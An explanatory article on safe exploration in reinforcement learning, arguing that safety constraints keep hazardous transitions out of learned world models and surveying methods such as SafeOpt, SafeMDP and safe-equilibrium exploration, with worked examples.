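# Safe exploration and the hazards missing from learned simulators

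## How agents learn simulators, and what safety constraints do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a driving program, improves by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Safe exploration means gathering new experience while obeying a safety constraint throughout learning. Many such agents also use their recorded experience to train a simulator, a model that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. A constraint that keeps the agent out of dangerous situations therefore also keeps those situations out of the simulator's training data.

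Researchers mostly call a learned simulator a world model, but they use the term loosely. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) because the field had no consensus on a definition. The narrower definition used here comes from *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which includes only learned models whose predictions depend on the action. It excludes a video generator that continues a street scene the same way whether the car brakes or accelerates.

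### States, actions and transitions

A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in it. A transition is a record of one step and consists of the state, the action, and the next state. For a car, the state might be its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the action might be the pressure on the brake. Real agents rarely have the full state and must infer what their cameras and sensors don't capture from what came before, but the reasoning below still applies.

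The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual recipe. Run some initial policy (a rule that picks an action in each state), save the transitions, and fit a model to them. In its simplest form the fitting is maximum likelihood:

choose θ to maximize Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and θ is the set of all adjustable numbers in the model. Training looks for the θ that makes the next states in the log most probable. The sum includes only recorded transitions.

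A driver with a notebook can also build a learned simulator, though a very small one. Suppose she never exceeds 50 km/h, and for some months she records her speed at each hard stop on a dry road and how far the car travels before stopping. If the brakes slow the car at a steady 7 meters per second squared, it travels about 5 meters from 30 km/h and about 14 from 50. She draws the best straight line through her data, which are spread evenly between those two speeds. Within that range, the line is never off by more than 40 centimeters. It is a simulator because it takes a speed and predicts where the car will stop.

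Some large systems predict the next camera image, while others predict only a compressed internal summary of the next state, often with the expected reward or harm. Engineers can also write a simulator by hand from physical equations. Wang and colleagues point out that the difference between physics simulators and learned ones matters for safety, because a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator's validity depends on its data and on how well it generalizes from them.

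### What learned simulators are for

Agents can use a simulator to plan. In model predictive control, a standard method, the planner proposes many short sequences of actions and the simulator predicts the outcome of each. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The planner in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) plans only three steps ahead, partly because long-range predictions become unreliable.

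An agent can also train inside the simulator instead of in the world, which is cheaper and avoids real damage. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Dreamer 4, whose developers fitted a simulator to 2,500 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, including their keystrokes and mouse movements. The policy first learned to imitate the human players, then improved entirely inside the simulator. A policy trained this way may never use the simulator after deployment, but it can keep any errors it learned there.

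Developers also use learned simulators to evaluate a finished policy before it runs on a physical machine. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight robot-control policies in a learned simulator, running each from the same 300 starting positions. The policies' success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The learned simulator ranked all eight in the same order as the conventional one, and its success rates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is good agreement, but the comparison was with another simulator and measured only task success. Some evaluations address harm directly. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists unsafe outcomes among the things developers now try to predict before deployment, and cites tests of safety-related behavior inside Veo, Google's video model.

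Finally, a learned simulator can check individual actions as they come up. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a method that generates a video of the future for each of several paths a car could take, then scores the videos for collisions, clearance, progress and comfort. The car is meant to follow the path with the best score. Missing hazards do the most direct harm in this use, because the check lets through any collision the simulator fails to predict, and the driving logs it learns from almost always end safely.

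### Why agents explore, and when they must be safe

An agent starts out not knowing which actions bring reward, and without other knowledge it can only find out by trying some of them. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei started from the consequence that an agent learning by trial and error will sometimes try harmful things. This rarely matters inside a simulator, but they expected it to matter more as training moved into the real world, where good simulators are hard to build.

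Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) make the same distinction in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. An agent with a faithful simulator or a massive dataset can train offline and doesn't need safe exploration. If neither exists, which they take to be the common case in robotics and driving, the agent has to learn while it operates, so every intermediate policy must be safe, including the poor early ones. Their formulation also doesn't allow the agent to avoid a violation by halting the run just before it happens.

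People use "safe agent" to mean either an agent whose final policy avoids harm, whatever it did during training, or one that avoids harm throughout training. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe exploration, illustrates the second meaning with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. To distinguish the two, Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the harm that the final policy does and, separately, the cost rate, which is the average harm per step over the whole of training.

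### Hard constraints and soft budgets

The usual formal frame is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward r for each step. The constrained version adds a cost c, which is zero for a harmless step and positive for a harmful one, and a budget d. The task is then to

maximize E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

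where each sum runs over one episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and E denotes the average over many episodes. Versions of the formula often discount later steps, which changes nothing here.

The E on the cost side means that the constraint applies to the average cost. With a budget of one violation per episode, a policy that completes nine episodes cleanly and commits ten violations in the tenth has met the constraint. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning (2026)* points out that a policy can stay within its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. This is a soft constraint, which limits the average amount of harm but not when harm occurs or how severe it is.

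A hard constraint allows no violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a condition on every single step:

P[c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ] = 1 for every t

A hard constraint keeps the cost at or below a threshold ξ with probability one. This form has been connected with safety during learning, in applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment. Intermediate versions include chance constraints, which limit the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state but still let a few episodes do so. A soft budget, which limits the average cost, becomes hard if it is reduced to zero, as *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every one of them is zero.

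Neither formula specifies whether the condition applies to the final policy or to all the policies before it. Ray and colleagues state that the constrained process defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself define how to explore acceptably. In practice, many algorithms learn the constraint by violating it. The common Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and raise the penalty whenever the measured cost exceeds the budget. An agent that starts without knowing where the hazards are therefore runs into them until the penalty is large enough to change its behavior.

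Experiments by Latyshev and colleagues make it possible to estimate how many unsafe steps this leaves in the log. The experiments use Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the task below, a simple robot steers toward a series of goals while avoiding marked hazard areas, and one unit of cost usually represents one step of unsafe contact. The last column multiplies the cost rate by the five million training steps.

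| Method | Budget per episode | Cost per episode at the end | Cost rate over training | Total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL (their own method) | close to zero | 1.5 | 0.0133 | about 66,500 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 13.5 | 0.0222 | about 111,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 19.7 | 0.0361 | about 180,500 |
| TD-MPC2 | none | 52.3 | 0.0515 | about 257,500 |

SPOWL ends up nearly safe, but it accumulates tens of thousands of violations first, and its developers list early violations as a limitation. PPO-Lagrangian never gets down to its budget of 2. These results would be intolerable for a physical robot, but they are tolerable here because the hazards in this family of tasks are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through unimpeded.

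Those violations also provide data for learning a simulator, though. A soft budget allows a few transitions from inside the forbidden states. At SPOWL's cost rate, they make up a little over one step in a hundred, and Latyshev and colleagues blame the imbalance between safe and unsafe transitions for slow learning of the costs. If a hard constraint holds throughout learning, the log contains no transitions from inside the forbidden states, although it may include states right up to the boundary. An agent under such a constraint has to stay in states from which it can show that it is able to remain safe, and it needs some prior knowledge of the environment to start.

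The most important states across that boundary form the hazard region, where harm occurs or can no longer be prevented. A car can be in this region before it hits anything. At 100 km/h, with the brakes described earlier, it needs 55 meters to stop, so if it is 40 meters from a stationary truck and has no room to swerve, it can no longer avoid a crash.

### Coverage, uncertainty and the limits of a held-out test

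Coverage is how well the training data represent the combinations of situation and action that the simulator will have to predict. A log may hold a million images of one crossroads but no case of a car running the red light there. Wang and colleagues stress that more images of the same crossroads will not fill this gap, because what is missing is the consequences of actions. Coverage appears to explain much of where simulators go wrong. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a simulator on 200 simulated control tasks and found that its plausible-looking but false predictions were concentrated in the parts of each task that the data seldom visited.

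Poor coverage produces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data rather than from chance in the world. Whether a pedestrian will step off the curb may be a matter of chance, and no quantity of recordings will make it certain. A few trials, however, would show how far a car slides on a surface it has never driven on. An ordinary simulator returns a prediction in either case, so developers need a way to measure its epistemic uncertainty. One way is to keep a range of models that fit the data about equally well, instead of only the single best θ, and see how far their predictions diverge. Hansen and Wang use a related method that takes less computation. They run one model several times from different random starting points and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

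The standard check on a learned model is a held-out test, in which the developer trains the model on part of the log and measures its prediction error on the rest. This catches a model that has memorized its training examples, but it cannot catch errors in situations outside the log, because the held-out part comes from the same source and has the same gaps. Two simulators that agree on every situation in the log get the same score, even if they contradict each other everywhere else. A larger held-out set would only measure that score more precisely.

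Learned simulators can perform very differently on data unlike the data they were trained on. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for comparing such models, tested them on held-out recordings of expert behavior, on random behavior, and on scenes with altered colors, shapes, sizes and backgrounds. For most models, even mild visual changes sharply reduced planning success. Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed, so plans may still fail where the measured error is low. The tests varied scenery and behavior but did not introduce any particular hazard.

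The driver's straight line would pass any held-out test she could build from her notebook, with errors of less than half a meter. At 100 km/h, it predicts a braking distance of about 35 meters, which would stop the car short of the truck 40 meters ahead, but the true distance is 55 meters. Another curve that fits the same notes might have overestimated the distance. To find the mistake, she would have to brake from 100 km/h or learn from another source that braking distance grows with the square of speed.

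## The argument that avoiding danger leaves it unmodeled

The driver's line goes wrong at 100 km/h because her notes stop at 50. If she keeps to 50 for safety's sake, her own caution causes the gap. Latyshev and colleagues describe the same conflict in general terms: an accurate simulator needs experience of potentially unsafe states, while an agent could avoid every violation only if it already knew all the hazards. The argument behind this has five premises:

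1. While it explores, the agent stays out of the hazard region.
2. The simulator learns only from that exploration.
3. Data from elsewhere do not determine the simulator's predictions inside the region.
4. Errors about the region cost more than errors about anything else.
5. Planners, policies or developers will rely on what the simulator predicts there.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the simulator's data is uninformative about the hazard region, and premises 4 and 5 imply that this matters. The simulator may still extrapolate correctly there, but its data can't show whether it has. All five premises need qualification.

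### Where the training data come from

A hard constraint that holds throughout learning makes premise 1 true by definition. A soft budget allows some violations, and how much a simulator can learn from one depends on whether recording continues afterward. SPOWL's robot drives through the hazard and keeps recording. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) trained simulated walking robots in tasks where a fall ends the episode, so the logs contain the step into the fall and nothing after it. Physical accidents more often end the recording too, because the machine breaks or someone switches it off. Under a soft budget, premise 1 therefore weakens from "never" to something like "seldom and briefly".

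Premise 2 is the easiest to deny. Developers can add crash records, human demonstrations or physical equations, and many simulators start from a model already trained on other recordings. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) offers one such counterexample in Prophet, a simulator that predicts the results of a robot arm's movements. For one set of tasks, the developers fine-tuned Prophet (trained it further) only on successful demonstrations, yet it generated realistic failures in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it.

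Prophet may have learned these failures from its earlier training, which would count against premise 2, or extrapolated them from the successes, which would count against premise 3. The result fits both explanations. The failures also resemble moments in the successful demonstrations, since an arm that reaches its target is short of it until then, whereas recordings of success contain nothing that close to a crushed hand.

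### What safe data leave open

Two mountains could be identical except for one ledge, which is solid on one mountain and crumbles on the other. An agent that never steps on the ledge records the same log on both. Any training procedure that uses only this log must therefore produce the same simulator for both mountains, and that simulator cannot be right about both ledges. Neither a bigger model nor a longer log that still avoids the ledge would help. No term of the sum in the maximum-likelihood formula involves the ledge, so any two values of θ whose predictions differ only there have the same likelihood.

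The usual answer is that a learner need not treat the two mountains as equally likely, because the ledge looks like the rock beside it, which held. This is reasonable, because people train simulators to generalize from similar cases, and it often works. But it assumes that the ledge is as firm as it looks, which the safe data can't confirm. Yang and colleagues prove that an agent cannot extend its safe zone beyond what its prior knowledge allows without some assumption of this kind, such as a limit on how fast the dynamics change between neighboring states.

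So premise 3 needs the qualification that data from elsewhere do not determine the predictions *unless an assumption connects the two places*. Current simulators can generalize badly to dangerous situations. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, two driving simulators tested half a second before a recorded collision depicted the crash in only 9% and 12% of scenes.

### Which errors are costly

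Suppose the ledge lies on a shortcut. Taking the shortcut saves a delivery robot 5 units, and the penalty for a fall is 1,000. The robot's simulator, trained only on firm paths, estimates the chance of a fall at 0.1%, but the true chance is 50%.

predicted value = 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = +4

true value = 5 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495

A planner that compares the shortcut's value of +4 with the ordinary path's value of zero takes the shortcut. It would do so whenever the predicted chance of falling was below 0.5%, where the expected loss from falling equals the 5 units saved. A prediction of 10% would still have been 40 percentage points too low, but the planner would have stayed on the ordinary path and lost nothing. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan counts as feasible or ranks as safest.

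Most errors about the hazard region do not change a planner's decision. If the planner rejects a crash at either 40 or 60 km/h, it does not matter which one the simulator predicts. Premise 4 is therefore too broad. The harmful errors are predictions so optimistic that a dangerous action looks worth taking.

The robot loses less per trip when the simulator overestimates the danger. If the true chance of a fall were 0.1% and the simulator predicted 50%, the robot would avoid the shortcut and give up 4 units on every trip. It would have to skip the shortcut about 124 times to lose as much as it loses, on average, in one mistaken crossing. Over a thousand trips, though, it would lose 4,000 units, as much as it would lose in four falls.

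A simulator can be right about most actions and still lead a planner to choose a deadly one. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 ledges, all of them deadly, and the simulator has a 2% chance of wrongly predicting that any given ledge is safe. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. When there is an error, a planner looking for the best route will pick a ledge wrongly predicted to be safe, because the others look bad. Wang and colleagues warn of this effect, in which optimization favors the actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

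### Three kinds of hazard knowledge

Whether people will rely on the simulator's predictions about the hazard region depends on what they need to know. They may need to know where danger begins, for example that a car doing 100 km/h must start braking 55 meters before the truck. They may also need to know how harm unfolds, including how fast the car hits the truck and what it strikes afterwards, or how to get back to safety or at least limit the damage.

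Avoiding danger also leaves an agent without data on how to recover from states outside the hazard region. A good driver can steer out of some skids. But an agent that may enter only states from which it can show it will stay safe must avoid skids until it can show it would regain control, so it gets no practice beforehand.

The uses of a simulator differ in which of these they require.

| Use | Where danger begins | How harm unfolds | How to recover |
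|---|---|---|---|
| Checking single actions | Always | If every available action does some harm | If refusing the action is not itself safe |
| Planning | Always | If every plan does some harm | If something can push the agent into danger |
| Training a policy | Always | If the penalty depends on severity | If the policy must handle emergencies |
| Evaluating a policy | Always | If the test measures severity | If the policy attempts recoveries |

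Evaluating a policy is the most demanding use of a learned simulator, because the policy may not be cautious. If it drives a car into a skid, the simulator has to predict the skid.

### Whether the boundary is enough

An agent that never enters the hazard region might seem to need to know only where it begins, just as hikers can keep to a path without knowing what a fall would do to them. Thomas and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. An engineer lists the states that count as violations, such as a robot lying on the floor or a car on the wrong side of the road. The agent can then look ahead to find the irrecoverable states, from which every sequence of actions leads to a violation, so the engineer doesn't have to list them. The method assumes that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps, H, after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. In their example of a car approaching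 a pedestrian, the driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop.

The agent then learns from a modified reward, under which a violation lasts forever and costs C at every step. Thomas and colleagues prove that in any state where a safe action exists, the best policy under this reward chooses one, provided that

C > (R − r) / γᴴ − R

Here R and r are the largest and smallest possible rewards for one step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later steps. The penalty has to outweigh any reward the agent can still collect between the point of no return and the harm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough if the harm comes within 10 steps. If the harm can take 500 steps to arrive, the penalty must exceed 151.

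This result assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. To extend it to a learned simulator, Thomas and colleagues require the simulator to predict a set of possible next states that always includes the real one, and the agent has to plan for the worst state in the set. The agent therefore needs to know what untried actions lead to in order to find the boundary. The driver can't know where to start braking from 100 km/h without knowing how far the car will travel before it stops. Thomas and colleagues expect the set to grow so large far from any recorded state that the agent may find no action it can show to be safe.

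In the experiments, the agent averaged the predictions of several models. This worked better than assuming the worst, probably because the worst case left the agent too cautious to explore. The agent committed a fraction of the violations that methods without a simulator did, but it still committed some.

Knowing the boundary of familiar states is enough for an agent that can always decline to act and will not be pushed across it. Some agents cross it without choosing to, because of a gust of wind, a worn brake or another driver. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes tests of a robot arm working near a vase in conditions that had changed since the simulator was trained. UNISafe, a method that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, had the lowest failure rate but often did not finish the task, because its safety policy kept taking over until the arm stalled. A second method used the robot's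 observations to estimate how wrong the simulator was. It pulled the arm back from the vase and then resumed the task, which required it to work with predictions for unfamiliar states.

### Heaven or Hell

An agent could also fill the gap in its model by exploring the dangerous states. Much of reinforcement learning theory permits this because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such a world contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake.

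Without that assumption, a single choice between two actions can defeat any learner. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first action. If that action leads to Hell, the agent ends up there with probability p, and if the second one does, with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so no rule for choosing can guarantee better odds than a coin toss. The agent finds out which action leads to Hell only after taking one of them, when it can no longer change the outcome.

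If the agent can also stay in the corridor for a modest reward, it can avoid Hell for certain, but only by giving up Heaven and never learning which door led where. An agent under a hard constraint is in this position whenever it cannot rule out harm.

Plaut and colleagues sort the known ways around this problem by what they assume. Some researchers assume that every error is recoverable. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy known to be safe. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and they assume that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They prove that how far the agent falls short of the mentor on average and how often it asks for help both fall toward zero over time. The agent no longer has to try potentially dangerous actions to learn about them, but the mentor has to know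 which action to take.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove a harsher result about asymptotically optimal agents, which never stop checking. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent's expected future reward is guaranteed to eventually approach the best attainable from its current situation. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because it has no better option left.

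The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, an assumption called No Heaven. Under these assumptions, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or reach a point after which it has no recurring, recognizable opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others.

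The proof uses a pair of environments much like the two mountains. Suppose the agent has jumped off a ledge n times, survived, and given up jumping for good. An imaginary environment could behave exactly like the real one until the next jump, then give maximal reward forever. Everything the agent has experienced fits both environments. The guarantee covers the imaginary one too, but there the agent misses Heaven by not jumping, which violates the guarantee. So an agent that meets the guarantee can't give up jumping for good.

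The same reasoning applies to every course of action a computer program could specify, in every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. If each attempt carries a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. At a 1% risk per attempt, fewer than one agent in a hundred survives 500 attempts.

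The theorem covers only agents with this very general guarantee, so it doesn't show that all exploration is fatal. It also doesn't establish when the disaster would happen. Agents that weigh the expected benefit of exploring against its downsides fall outside the theorem, and they may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can always collect a reward of ½. A second action gives nothing at first but may begin to give a reward of 1 at some unknown step, and the agent initially thinks there is an even chance that it never will. One early try is worth making, since it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying, and would never discover rewards that begin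 at step 150.

Cohen and colleagues consider this behavior reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

### Why the gap persists

An agent that has stopped exploring is in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a situation in which each player acts in the best way given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. Their beliefs about what would happen if someone acted differently may be false, but as long as play repeats itself, nobody observes anything that contradicts them.

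A false belief that stops people from trying something can outlast one that leads them to try it. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) compare the two kinds of belief in *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique*. A government that wrongly expects permanent inflation to bring a permanent boom may try it and see from the results that it was wrong, but one that wrongly expects a good policy to fail leaves it untried and gets no such results.

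In one example, an international agency sets policy for two countries that want foreign investment. Both countries normally grant investors a monopoly. Occasionally one refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. The agency estimates from these records that monopolies are worth 3.3 per country and that refusing them is worth nothing. If both countries refused at once, each would gain 4, but they never do, so the agency keeps recommending monopolies.

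Experimenting can correct the false beliefs that avoidance preserves, and patient players experiment more because they have longer to benefit from what they learn. But Fudenberg and Levine note that although patient players correct false beliefs about a single step off the usual path, false beliefs about what lies two or more steps off it can persist. They prove this for games between players, so it applies to robots only by analogy. Still, it suggests that an agent might learn from a few brief violations where danger begins, but not how harm unfolds or how to recover.

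Safe exploration can come to a similar standstill. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly explores its whole safe zone, improves its model with the new data, and uses the better model to extend the zone. Eventually the agent can't extend the zone without a better model, which would require data from outside the zone. They call this the equilibrium of safe exploration, and some states that are actually safe may remain outside the zone when the agent reaches it.

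The hot stove effect biases the remaining errors toward pessimism. It is named after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learners who repeat whatever has gone well become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. They stop collecting evidence about these options and so overlook good ones.

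The bias appears even if the learner samples a disappointing option less often instead of avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which the payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Ten new samples shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one new sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. The final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero. This bias fades as samples accumulate, but a learner that avoids the option completely collects no more samples.

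Taken alone, the hot stove effect is mildly reassuring about safety. If an agent is free to act on its beliefs, its remaining errors should be mostly pessimistic, because acting on the optimistic ones exposes them. On the shortcut, a robot that relies on the 0.1% estimate will fall after two crossings on average, and the fall will correct the estimate but incur a loss of 1,000.

A hard constraint keeps the robot off the ledge whatever value the simulator predicts, so the robot never has the fall that would correct the false +4. The error can remain indefinitely without causing an accident. It becomes dangerous when someone relaxes the constraint, or uses the same simulator to train or test a robot without one.

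## How far safely collected data can reach

A robot can learn something about a ledge without stepping on it if it can assume a limit on how much the ledge differs from the rock beside it. A family of exploration methods relies on such limits. The agent starts in places it knows to be safe, measures how far it is from danger, works out which neighboring places must also be safe, and moves there to measure again. This can bring it almost to the edge of the hazard region without a violation, but it learns much less about what lies beyond.

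### Certifying a place before visiting it

The usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity. A quantity is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. If a safety margin, which is positive wherever the agent is safe, has this property and equals m > 0 at one point, it stays positive at every point closer than m/L. One measurement therefore certifies all of those points as safe.

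Imagine a robot driving down a gentle slope toward water in the dark. It can measure its height above the water but can't see ahead. Its height in centimeters is 10 − x, where x is the distance driven in meters, so the water begins at x = 10. The robot doesn't know this formula and assumes only that the ground never falls by more than 2 centimeters per meter.

At the start the robot is 10 centimeters up. The ground would need at least 5 meters to fall that far, so the robot certifies everything up to x = 5 and drives there. It now measures a height of 5 centimeters, which certifies another 2.5 meters and takes it to 7.5. The next measurement takes it to 8.75. Each move covers half the remaining distance, so after n moves the robot is at

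xₙ = 10 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

After ten moves it is about a centimeter from the water, and it never observes anything beyond x = 10. It knows almost exactly where the danger begins, but not how deep the water is or whether it could drive out again.

If the robot had assumed the true limit of 1 centimeter per meter, it would have certified all 10 meters at once. With an overcautious limit of 4, it would have reached 9.44 meters after ten moves. With a limit of 0.5, it would have certified the first 20 meters and driven into the water.

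Measurement error leaves a strip that the robot can never certify. If each reading could be off by half a centimeter, the robot has to subtract 0.5 before working out how far it can go. Even if the readings happen to be exact, it certifies up to 4.75, then 7.125, then 8.3125, in shrinking steps that approach 9.5. Averaging many readings narrows the strip if the errors are random.

The water might also be only a flooded trench, with dry ground from x = 12 onward. The robot will never certify that ground from its own side. The trench is always closer than the far bank, so any measurement that let the robot certify the bank would also let it certify the trench, which can't happen if the assumed limit is valid. If the trench ends somewhere, the robot may be able to drive around it, but only if it can certify every place along the way.

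### SafeOpt and SafeMDP

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this reasoning to noisy measurements. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a few measurements. At every point x the Gaussian process gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and larger far from them. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) describes how SafeOpt turns these into a range of plausible values:

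μ(x) ± √β σ(x)

A larger β makes the range wider and the method more cautious. Call the bottom of the range l(x) and the top u(x). Each round then has three steps:

1. Certify a point x′ if some point x already known to be safe satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the points and h is the lowest acceptable margin.
2. Among the certified points, find those that could be the best option, and those where a reading as high as u(x) would certify somewhere new.
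3. Measure whichever of these has the widest range, and update the Gaussian process.

SafeOpt suits problems such as tuning a drone's controller, where the agent can try any certified setting directly. A robot on the ground has to travel, and it could reach a safe place that has no safe way out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore added further requirements in an algorithm called SafeMDP. Starting from a safe set S, the agent may extend its exploration only to

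R(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R_ret(S)

The first set contains the states that the Lipschitz rule certifies. The agent must also be able to reach a new state from S in one step and return to S through certified states, though the return may take many steps. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, in a finite number of measurements and without a violation.

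SafeMDP was tested on a simulated rover, with elevation data from a 120-by-70-meter patch of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the patch included a crater that it could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Without the return requirement, the rover soon got stuck. Without the slope limit, it crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.

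The proof doesn't fully cover this test. Turchetta and colleagues found the settings it requires too conservative, so they used a fixed β meant to ensure safety at each step rather than over the whole run. They also tuned the Gaussian process to the terrain. SafeMDP assumes that the agent already knows where each action leads, so the rover learned a map of dangerous slopes rather than a simulator of its own motion.

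### The safe-exploration equilibrium

An agent that doesn't know what its actions do can't be sure of reaching the place it has certified. Like Thomas and colleagues, Yang and colleagues handle this with a model that predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model well calibrated if the set always contains the true next state.

They then define a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and every possible next state has at least one action in the zone. If the model is well calibrated, an agent that takes only actions in the zone stays safe forever.

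To find the largest such zone, their method asks how soon harm could come if the agent acted as well as possible and the world turned out as badly as the model allows. It solves this equation for every state x and action u:

G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) · γ · max over x′ of min over u′ of G(x′, u′)

Here c(x) is 1 if state x violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, x′ ranges over the possible next states, u′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is between 0 and 1. If a violation could come after N steps, G equals γᴺ. G is zero only if no violation can ever follow, and the pairs with G = 0 make up the zone.

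The agent explores the whole zone and records the true outcome of every action in it, which removes all uncertainty there. But to extend the zone, it must also rule out some possible next state for a state-action pair outside the zone, where it has no data. Yang and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuity to do this.

For example, let the states be positions on a line, with everything above 6 dangerous. Under the model, an untried action could lead anywhere from 0 to 8, so the agent can't take it. The agent then tries a similar state-action pair, at a distance of 1, and ends up at position 4. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, the untried action must lead somewhere between 2 and 6. The action can now join the zone if the agent has a safe way to continue from each of those positions.

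The safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) algorithm alternates between finding the largest zone the model allows and using data from that zone to narrow the model's sets of possible next states. The zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never grows, so with a finite number of states and actions the process must reach the equilibrium of safe exploration, where neither can improve.

Ruling out every next state that conflicts with continuity is computationally hard, so SEE uses a shortcut that can leave some of them in. Yang and colleagues tested it on a double integrator (an object the agent pushes back and forth along a line), a pendulum, and a unicycle steering around an obstacle, and found no violations. The last column shows how much of the truly safe zone the agent found.

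| Task | Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds | Share of safe zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 (the true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.6% |
| Unicycle | 3.00 | 10 | 96% |

On the slope, an overcautious limit only slowed the robot down, but here, raising the constant from 1.90 to 2.00 stops exploration almost completely. The change is probably so abrupt because the states lie on a grid with a spacing of 1. A constant of 2.00 allows the outcomes of neighboring pairs to lie exactly two grid squares apart, which 1.90 rules out.

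The agent also needs some knowledge of the system at the start. In the double integrator runs, Yang and colleagues normally gave it the true model in a small area around the resting state. When they reduced that area to the resting state alone, the agent found 0.04% of the safe zone.

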